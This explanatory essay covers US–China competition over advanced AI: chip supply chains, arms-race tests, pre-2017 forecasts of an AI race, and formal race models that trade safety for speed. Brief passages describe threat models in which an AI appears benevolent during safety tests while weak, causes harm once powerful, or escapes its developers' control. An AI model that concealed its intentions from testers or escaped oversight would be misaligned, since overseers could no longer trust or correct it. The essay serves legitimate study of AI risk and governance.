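# US–China competition over advanced AI: early forecasts, policy and the effect on safety

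## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2017 both governments have treated leadership in the technology as a national goal. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American administrations of both parties responded with measures to stay ahead, and the Trump White House's July 2025 action plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Many American politicians and company heads now describe AI as a race that one of the two countries will win.

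Researchers disagree about whether the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI. A government that believes it is in a race has reason to skip safety precautions and to suspect any rival that proposes taking them together, whether or not it is right about the race. It therefore helps to ask separately what the two countries are actually doing and how belief in a race affects the chances of cooperation.

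### Four contests

Talk of "the AI race" usually combines several contests, and a country can be good at one part of AI and mediocre at another. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, divided the competition into models, computing infrastructure, global standards and physical systems such as robots in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He and Jim Mitre had earlier counted five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. This section covers four contests: the most capable models, use across the economy, military uses, and the supply of chips and standards.

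Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and American companies make the best of them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) put the top Chinese models several months or more behind. Some of the American companies also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a higher standard for AGI, comparing it with the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people in almost every field.

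The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" can mean different things depending on who uses them and in which language. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese document that uses it may be referring to AI with wide applications rather than a machine with godlike abilities. Donald Trump and his officials say "superintelligence" or "SI" when they mean AI in general, as the news site Rediff explained in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

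Chan thinks Beijing is focused on using AI across the economy. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that AGI is not their goal. Nobody has a good measure of which country leads in using AI this way. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that the available measures contradict one another, and cites a McKinsey survey that put Greater China and North America level on commercial applications.

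The two countries' military competition covers weapons, cyber operations and the speed of command decisions. Outsiders see little of the Chinese side, but *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that at least seven university laboratories with ties to the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced American chips. One stated purpose of the American limits on selling these chips is to keep them from the Chinese military.

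Finally, the two countries are competing to make the hardware that everyone else needs and to get other countries to adopt their chips, models and technical rules. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The two countries had already competed over 5G mobile networks in this way, and Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* warned at the time that the world might split into two technological spheres.

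The United States leads in building the best models but trails in supplying the free ones that developers build on. According to Chan, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though American firms still earn far more money from theirs. Airbnb is based in San Francisco, close to the laboratories that make the world's strongest models, but its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that its customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, because Qwen is fast, capable and cheap. Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. It is not obvious which country should get the credit when an American company works better thanks to a Chinese model.

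In The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, Nicholas Wright of the think tank CSIS compared the two countries to carmakers, saying that America builds the best racing cars and China the best reasonably priced family saloons. Which country is ahead depends on what is being compared.

### Who acts on each side

Private companies build most of the advanced AI in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers. Nvidia designs the chips. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, much of it on data centers.

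Several parts of the US government influence these companies. The White House sets overall policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips may be exported, and the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers. The Defense Department buys AI and funds military work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the administration on its AI discussions with Beijing. Congress holds hearings and writes bills that are often tougher on China than the president's policy.

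Nvidia has called the export controls misguided and wants to sell to China, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked for tighter controls. Both argue that their approach is the way for America to stay ahead.

China's party leadership, under Xi Jinping, sets the country's direction. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and the Commerce Ministry answers foreign trade restrictions with its own. Vice-Premier He Lifeng handles trade talks with Washington, as Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* describes. Some local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. State-backed bodies also pay for a larger share of AI infrastructure than such bodies do in America, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*.

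Private firms build most of the AI models in China, as they do in the United States. They include large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about reaching AGI, so the claim that "China is pursuing AGI" can be true of some Chinese companies even if it isn't true of the government.

### Compute and the chip supply chain

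Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A developer with more of it can train larger and more capable models. Every request to a model also uses compute, so a firm short of chips may be unable to offer a good model at scale. Kahl estimates that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Differences in spending widen the gap. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

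Compute is also easier for governments to restrict than ideas about how to build models. Those ideas spread through research papers and people changing jobs, which customs controls can't stop. Chips are physical goods, and the best ones depend on a handful of companies in a few countries.

American firms, above all Nvidia, dominate chip design, the first step in the supply chain. TSMC manufactures most of the chips in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

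China cannot buy those machines. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older equipment and expose the same layer of a chip several times to get comparable detail. This works, but it produces fewer usable chips, and each costs more. Chan regards manufacturing, rather than chip design, as China's main near-term bottleneck. Chinese chips still took nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of that share. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more of the market.

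The United States does not control this supply chain either. It has had to get Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says they did so unwillingly. It also depends on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

China's strongest source of leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in motor magnets and many other products. It controls roughly 80 percent of several layers of the hardware supply chain for humanoid robots, including magnets, and its export restrictions have already affected Tesla's robot project. Beijing agreed to ease the restrictions in October 2025 as part of a trade truce, but a year later its rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 percent below their earlier level, according to CSIS figures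 in CNN's report on the Shenzhen meeting (2026). Each country can hurt the other's AI industry by restricting supplies that the other can't quickly replace.

### When competition becomes racing

All of this is competition, which does not have to endanger anyone by itself. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely and still maintain their engines. Racing, by contrast, means giving up safety or taking other risks to be ahead of a rival.

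"Arms race" has a narrower meaning than "competition". In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test: two states of roughly comparable strength must both be raising military spending abnormally fast, each in response to the other. He considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal and growth above 10 percent a sign of an arms race. The defense analyst Paul Scharre applied the test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that AI did not meet it. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre later put the share at roughly 1 percent in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

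The Pentagon's AI request grew by around 31 percent a year, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). These dollar figures differ from Scharre's because people disagree about what to count as AI in a defense budget. Still, Wallace's test concerns total military spending, and an item this small barely affects the total. The larger problem with the test is that most AI money is private and civilian, so two countries could fail the test year after year while their companies took serious risks to get ahead.

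Race framing describes AI policy as a contest between states that one of them will win. Trump's remark of September 2026, "whoever wins AI, wins", is a clear example. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race, which matters because either can exist without the other.

Describing AI competition as a race can help create one, through what political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as the problem that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, for example, the other army's human officers become too slow, so it automates as well. Neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over a war than before. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, adds that making a rival less secure can be useful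 because it may deter an attack, and that the harm depends on how the rival responds. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that race framing sets up a spiral in which each government reads the other's AI investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more, and the new spending then looks like proof that the race was real.

How much risk a state should accept depends on what it would lose by coming second. Arguments about that loss rely mostly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The reasoning is that AI able to improve itself could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and the leader could then disarm everyone else. If that is right, second place is worth nothing and even a large gamble can look sensible.

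Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI could let one country dominate the world. Discoveries leak, so when the leader speeds up, its followers tend to speed up too, and many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network that an AI could attack. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously but still reject racing. An AI powerful enough to give a country such dominance might also escape that country's control, and haste makes this more likely. Their argument seems to me harder for advocates of racing to answer, because it starts from the advocates' own main premise.

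A shortcut on safety does not by itself show that two countries are racing. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager attributed the rush to a funding deadline. An AI company may likewise take safety shortcuts because of a domestic competitor. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Better evidence of a race between countries would be a government or developer dropping a precaution because of what the other country is doing. The evidence would be stronger still if the precaution were restored once the rival fell behind.

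Some officials have said they would accept more risk from AI in order to move faster. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. He was declaring a willingness to race, at least in military AI, but his statement is not evidence of whether anyone skipped tests.

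Rendall and colleagues look for broader signs: secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and leaders who talk and act as if they must reach superintelligence first. They find that China does not clearly show these signs and that Washington shows them inconsistently, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The chip sales are weaker evidence than they seem, because an official who thinks victory means a world running on American technology would see selling chips to China as a way of winning. Washington also announced new restrictions shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026.

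If China pooled its scarce chips in one state project, that would be much harder to explain as ordinary competition. As of May 2026, Transformer had found no concerted move of that kind.

The rivalry took shape through these episodes:

- Before 2017: early forecasts of a race between states
- 2013: a formal model of racing, and its successors
- July 2017: China's New Generation AI Development Plan
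- 2016 to 2025: the rise of "winning" as American policy
- October 2022 to November 2026: US export controls on AI chips
- January 2025: the release of DeepSeek's R1 model
- November 2024: the proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI
- 2018 to 2026: the use of China as an argument against regulation and pauses
- 2023 to November 2026: government talks on AI risk, up to the Shenzhen meeting

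## Forecasts made before 2017

Between 1983 and 2014, several writers predicted that rivals would compete to build intelligent machines. The most confident wrongly expected America's rival to be Japan. Two later writers expected the United States and China to compete over AI for military reasons. Others explained why a race might happen without saying which countries would be in it. Most of them thought governments would eventually run the important projects, and none expected that one government would be able to withhold chips from another.

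### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. People would be able to talk to these machines in ordinary language, and the machines would understand pictures, learn, and make decisions. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected the participating companies to match or double that sum. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the best-known AI researchers in the United States, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, told Americans that the plan threatened their country's lead in computing. They made this argument in *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a long extract from their 1983 book.

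Their argument was mainly about trade. They also saw consequences for national defense, but they expected countries to compete in "the international marketplace". Wealth had once come from land, labor and capital, they wrote, and in future it would come from knowledge. Japan had no natural resources and little farmland, so it had a stronger motive than most countries to bet on machines that could reason. Such machines would help it design better goods and make its professionals far more productive. They expected a small early advantage to grow until it was decisive.

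Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought that even partial success of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would put the country far ahead in the world's information business. The project's institute in Tokyo was modestly equipped when they visited in August 1982. Forty researchers sat at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had insisted that everyone except himself be under thirty-five. Feigenbaum and McCorduck admitted that most American graduate students would have scorned the equipment, but they remained just as confident in their forecast.

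Reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote that it "points with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment. According to *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a 1984 newspaper review, the book called for an American national effort on the scale of the space program, and Gordon Bell, a pioneer of the minicomputer, was also alarmed.

The US government responded with a military program, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for the program in October 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next ten years. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It had its own reasons for wanting these systems, but the Japanese project made it easier to get the money from Congress. American computer companies also set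 up a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

The Japanese project ended in 1992, after ten years, without a machine that could do what the government had promised. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, to run programs written as logical rules. By then, cheap general-purpose chips had caught up with such specialized hardware. Expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by human specialists, had also disappointed many of the companies that bought them. The Japanese government offered the project's software for free, but few people wanted it. Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either.

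Part of the trouble was that the plan put engineering and science on the same timetable. A competent team can build a parallel computer in ten years, but common-sense reasoning needed discoveries that nobody knew how to make, and setting a deadline did not help.

### Vinge on bans

In his talk *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) said he expected machines more intelligent than people within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030.

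Vinge did not think governments could prevent this, even if all of them understood and feared the danger. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not say who that would be, and the argument applies to any rival, which helps explain why it has lasted. An American could have made it about Japan in 1983 and can make it about China today. The argument depends on Vinge's assumption that someone capable will always stay outside the ban.

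Vinge also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine harmless would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favor the dangerous version. If he is right, things could go badly even without reckless developers, simply because developers want the better product.

### De Garis on China and the "artilect war"

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, mentioned China, but he is known for predicting a war between supporters and opponents of building advanced AI, not between China and the United States. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper with the same title as his 2005 book, he predicted a war late this century over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than the human brain. "Cosmists" would want to build them, while "Terrans", fearing that artilects would exterminate humanity, would strike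 first to stop them while they still could. He expected the war to kill billions of people.

In the paper, de Garis cited rivalry between the United States and China as one of several reasons why the Cosmists would be hard to stop. He expected China to overtake the United States as the century's dominant power and relations between the two to get worse. Neither defense ministry could then let the other get ahead in designing "intelligent soldier" robots, so both would want to keep building. He thought military momentum would be even greater than commercial momentum, although he expected artificial brains to become the world's largest industry. He did not expect the rivalry between states to last. By the middle of the century there would probably be a world government, which the Terrans would seize in a coup.

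De Garis wrote this while directing the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University in China. The project by itself gave little reason to fear Chinese competition. It had 3 million yuan for four years, a little over $400,000 at the time, to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. Japan's government had promised more than a thousand times as much in 1981.

Some of his predictions have already failed. He extended the trend in chip-making to predict a hand-held device that would store one bit on every atom by about 2020, but nobody built one. He estimated the death toll by extending a line through only three data points, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. It is too early to judge his forecast of the war itself, which he placed decades from now.

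### Shulman and Armstrong on arms control

Vinge's claim about bans became a standard reply to anyone who wanted to slow AI down. People who made it often pointed out that treaties had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a small organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds (Shulman 2009). Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the argument in more detail. China does not appear in the 2009 abstract or the 2011 text, where the competitors are "states" or "powers".

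Some forecasters before 2017 did not expect AI weapons to change the balance of power much. A country that fell slightly behind in drones could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried instead about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The case that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage rests on the same idea. A state might start an "AI Manhattan Project" to get such systems a few months before anyone else, and might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals.

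For comparison, they noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Gaps like these would be more than enough. The current American lead over China matters enormously if an intelligence explosion happens and much less if it doesn't, so its importance can't be judged from its size alone.

Shulman and Armstrong also thought that AI would be more dangerous to develop than the bomb had been. Some Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. History therefore offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. AI might carry such a risk, because a system could appear benevolent during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it had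 more power. The whole world would bear that risk, but whoever finished first would get most of the gains, so each competitor would have a reason to accept more danger than was good for the world as a whole. The countries least worried about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

All this gives states more reason to agree on limits than they had with nuclear weapons, but Shulman and Armstrong expected agreement to be harder. Bombs need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor across whole countries. Punishment would also come too late, since a country that cheated successfully might be strong enough to ignore it. They saw some hope in early AI systems, which a leading power might use to enforce safety rules afterwards. They also described a simple mathematical model of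 such a race, and both returned to the subject with Nick Bostrom in 2013.

Shulman and Armstrong's point about computers has held up worst. The most capable models now depend on scarce advanced chips, which has made hardware much easier to monitor than they feared. Shulman's former employer, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now bases its proposals on this dependence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues there propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify that members comply. Verification would still be difficult, because smugglers move chips and better methods let developers do more with fewer of them.

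### Miller's scenarios

The economist James D. Miller was far more specific about the countries in *Singularity Rising* (2012). He wrote that the first nation to build an obedient superintelligence could shut down its rivals' projects at once. He used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why nations could still go "full throttle" even if they knew haste might destroy the world. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

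Miller posted extracts from the book in the comments under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The extracts are speeches by an American president to his generals. In one, the whole Chinese program is twenty software engineers, so the CIA has little hope of getting inside it. The president has considered letting each country monitor the other, but he realizes that both would set up a fake program for the other to watch, and he orders his own team to hurry.

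In a scenario from another speech, the Chinese project is large enough for American spies to find, and the president orders his generals to bomb it because it will finish a few months before the American one. A small project can escape both inspectors and bombers. Real projects have turned out to be large, which makes a treaty easier to check and an attack easier to plan.

In the most extreme speech, the president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. His advisers believe that a Chinese AI would have a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. With China gone, the American team could spend ten years making its own AI safe. He decides that this justifies more than a billion deaths, since a safe AI would let trillions of people live later. He also admits that he would deceive the Chinese to win even if their AI were just as safe as his. Concern for safety and the wish to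 win therefore lead him to the same orders, and his generals cannot tell which motive he is acting on.

These are thought experiments. Miller gave them no dates or probabilities of their own, so it would be unfair to count the war as a failed prediction. His choice of China was not unusual by then. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reported that cadets and staff he had talked to at the West Point military academy did not expect the US government to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then build it first. He added that, from the government's point of view, the risks of "Chinese AI+ (say)" would be far greater than those of an American system. The "(say)" suggests that China was the obvious example and that he had no particular Chinese project in mind.

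### Bostrom, Tomasik and the role of governments

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. *Superintelligence 28*, part of a chapter-by-chapter reading guide, gives the main step in the argument, which is that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. This applies to any competing projects, and the guide's summary mentions no country. Bostrom considered the possibility that a state might nationalize a promising project on its territory, and he favored collaboration partly because it would reduce the rush. He also pointed out that faster computers would leave less time to work on safety.

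Bostrom also thought rival teams would keep what they learned about controlling AI to themselves. In a later revision of the essay under which Miller posted his extracts, Tomasik (2013) objected that rivals would also keep quiet about how to make AI more capable, which would slow everyone down. He could not tell which effect was larger.

Brian Tomasik called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility" and was fairly sure that governments would take over. In the original version of his essay, the US military would at some point confiscate the leading project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", which became "Google or Facebook" in the 2016 revision. He added a remark by Sam Altman, by then a co-founder of OpenAI, that governments would probably outspend any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously. Governments might still take over, but so far American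 companies have far outspent the Pentagon on AI.

Tomasik was less gloomy than Miller about cooperation, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and can reward good behavior and punish bad. A treaty might also be easier for two governments to make than for a dozen private laboratories. He quoted the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever stopped a technology that the United States wanted and could build. He contrasted this with the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. These points are compatible if governments mostly ban technologies they can do without, but a government that thinks AI will decide who runs the world would not consider it one of them.

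### How the forecasts compare with events

The table scores each forecast on five points. "Open" means that events up to late 2026 do not settle the matter.

| Forecast | Rival | Driver | Private firms | Chips | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Events to late 2026* | United States and China | Mostly commercial money, with military motives in policy | Build most of the advanced AI in both countries | A few firms make the best ones; Washington limits exports | Rivalry is a common argument against regulation |
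| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Japan: wrong | Trade first, then defense: largely right | Partners in a state project: partly right | Parallel computers for logical rules: partly right | No claim |
| Vinge, 1993 | None named | Every kind of advantage: largely right | No claim | Hardware must come first: largely right | Competition favors less restricted machines: open |
| De Garis, 2005 and 2008 | United States and China: right | Military above all: partly right | Artificial brains become the largest industry: open | One bit per atom by about 2020: wrong | Both militaries insist on building: open |
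| Shulman and Armstrong, 2009 and 2011 | None named | Military advantage: partly right | Governments secure control: wrong so far | Computers are hard to monitor: too pessimistic | States accept dangerous research to get ahead: open |
| Miller, 2012 | United States and China: right | Military: partly right | State programs: wrong so far | A small hidden team may be enough: wrong so far | Each side hurries despite the danger: open |
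| Bostrom, 2014 | Unnamed projects | The gains from being first: largely right | A state might take over: not so far | Faster computers leave less time: open | All sides sacrifice safety: open |

The clearest mistake the forecasts share is in the column on private firms. One of the first people to comment online on Shulman and Armstrong's text asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and calls both barely controlled.

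A military motive explains only part of what happened, though it was a reasonable guess. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrongly expected the rival to be Japan, but they came closer on this point than the writers who correctly named China.

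Most of the forecasters imagined a laboratory or government skipping safety precautions to finish first. So far, the effect of rivalry is easiest to see in politics. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers and company heads, especially in the United States, have increasingly used talk of an arms race since 2022 to resist domestic regulation and internationally agreed limits. This makes it easier to skip precautions, but it doesn't show that anyone has skipped them because of China, which would be needed to confirm the forecasts.

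### Hindsight

De Garis and Miller look perceptive today because they named China, which a forecaster could also have done by picking the country that seemed likeliest to overtake the American economy. A forecaster using that rule would have picked Japan in 1983 and China in 2008. De Garis more or less used it, since he named China because of its general rise and said nothing about Chinese AI companies or the country's access to chips. If Japan's Fifth Generation project had succeeded, people would now admire Feigenbaum and McCorduck for their foresight and regard de Garis's remark about soldier robots as a curiosity.

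*AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on how to judge old forecasts, warns that people easily come to see past events as inevitable and to believe that everyone at the time should have foreseen them. The Japanese case helps counter this because the forecast was reasonable. The project had a budget, a schedule, eight large companies behind it and the support of a government with an excellent industrial record, and one of the forecast's authors was an expert in the field. Few, if any, 1983 predictions about AI were better supported, yet this one was wrong about both the technology and the country.

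Many of the later forecasts avoided that fate by being vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and "open" is the most common verdict in the table's last column. Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom were mostly explaining what would follow if certain conditions held, so whether the US and China end up in a race does not by itself show whether their arguments are correct.

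Anyone who dismissed every bold claim about AI in 2016 as hype because of the Fifth Generation project would have been badly surprised by the following ten years. The project is still a clear example of the overselling that many people associate with AI, a common view that Muehlhauser (2016) mentions in a study of past predictions.

Forecasting a race can also help to start one. Before Tomasik published his essay, a friend warned him that governments might take the idea seriously and begin racing sooner. Tomasik decided the risk was small because movies had already made powerful AI a familiar idea. He also thought that governments with decades to think would be more likely to cooperate than to panic. The American response to Japan lends some support to the friend's concern, since the US government put about $1 billion into military computing partly because of a predicted Japanese lead that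 never appeared. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger now in that China may feel compelled to race if talk of a race spreads.

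## The 2013 race model and its successors

Most mathematical work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. When teams know each other's strength, the amount depends on how far ahead the leading team is and how much its rivals mind losing. The teams could be companies or countries, and the report mentions neither the United States nor China.

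A model of this kind describes what sensible competitors would do if its assumptions were true, which is not evidence that anyone is racing. Other researchers have since changed those assumptions, and some of the original conclusions have held up better than others.

### The rules of the race

Each team has a fixed capability for building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of a working AI and a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms every team equally.

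A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures what a team loses by coming second as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. A government could detest its rival and still have low enmity if it feared the disaster enough.

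### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, both know who is stronger, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to it, because its safety level is its chance of success. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins, and the trailing team can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

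*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to undercut it, so it chooses safety *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. This matches the report's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. The trailing team would then have to drop its safety to just under 0.3 to win, and it can expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose safety 0.6 instead, the trailing team could win with safety just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 it would get by staying behind.

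Armstrong and colleagues do not say what safety level the trailing team chooses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that the trailing team sets its safety at (1 − *e*) times the leader's, or 0.3 in the example. This makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose if it became any safer. The simple version of the model has other stable outcomes too, because a team that is going to lose anyway has no reason to prefer one safety level to another. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a single answer by adding luck to the contest and then shrinking it toward zero, which again gives *D*/*e*.

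Here the more capable team always wins, and the danger is that it cuts its own precautions so that the other team won't try to overtake it. Rendall and colleagues warn of a different danger, that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also compared different levels of knowledge. They gave each team a random capability between zero and some maximum. Safety only runs from 0 to 1, so when the maximum is high, capability usually matters more than skimping on safety, and the risk is lower. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1.

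| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk from zero to 42 percent. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners on safety would add risk to a win it might have had anyway. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

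Knowing a rival's capability can reduce the risk. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams that know both capabilities face a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know neither capability, but it is hard to see how a government could keep its own laboratories from knowing how capable they are.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more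 developers shifts those resources toward speed.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. In real research, a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, states stay careful because cutting corners does little to improve their chances of winning.

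Luck also changes how information affects safety. When a race is not very decisive, public knowledge makes it safer than private knowledge does, mainly because a state that sees it is far behind competes less. Public knowledge is more dangerous when the race is very decisive and enmity is high, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. In one simulation, the effect reversed at a decisiveness of 6, where a score advantage of 0.2 gives a state about a 77 percent chance of winning.

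Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Credible information might have prevented some of that buildup. The example shows that ignorance can lead a state to arm faster, but not that it can lead a state to skip safety tests.

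They also consider races in which the loser can cause the disaster too, for example by running dangerous tests before the winner finishes. This raises the risk, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. The United States and China would be in this position if both were testing systems that could do worldwide harm.

### Races with many rounds

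In the 2013 model, the teams chose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets them choose again in every round and copy strategies that have worked for others. A team that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In the main version, the setback hurts only the team that took the risk.

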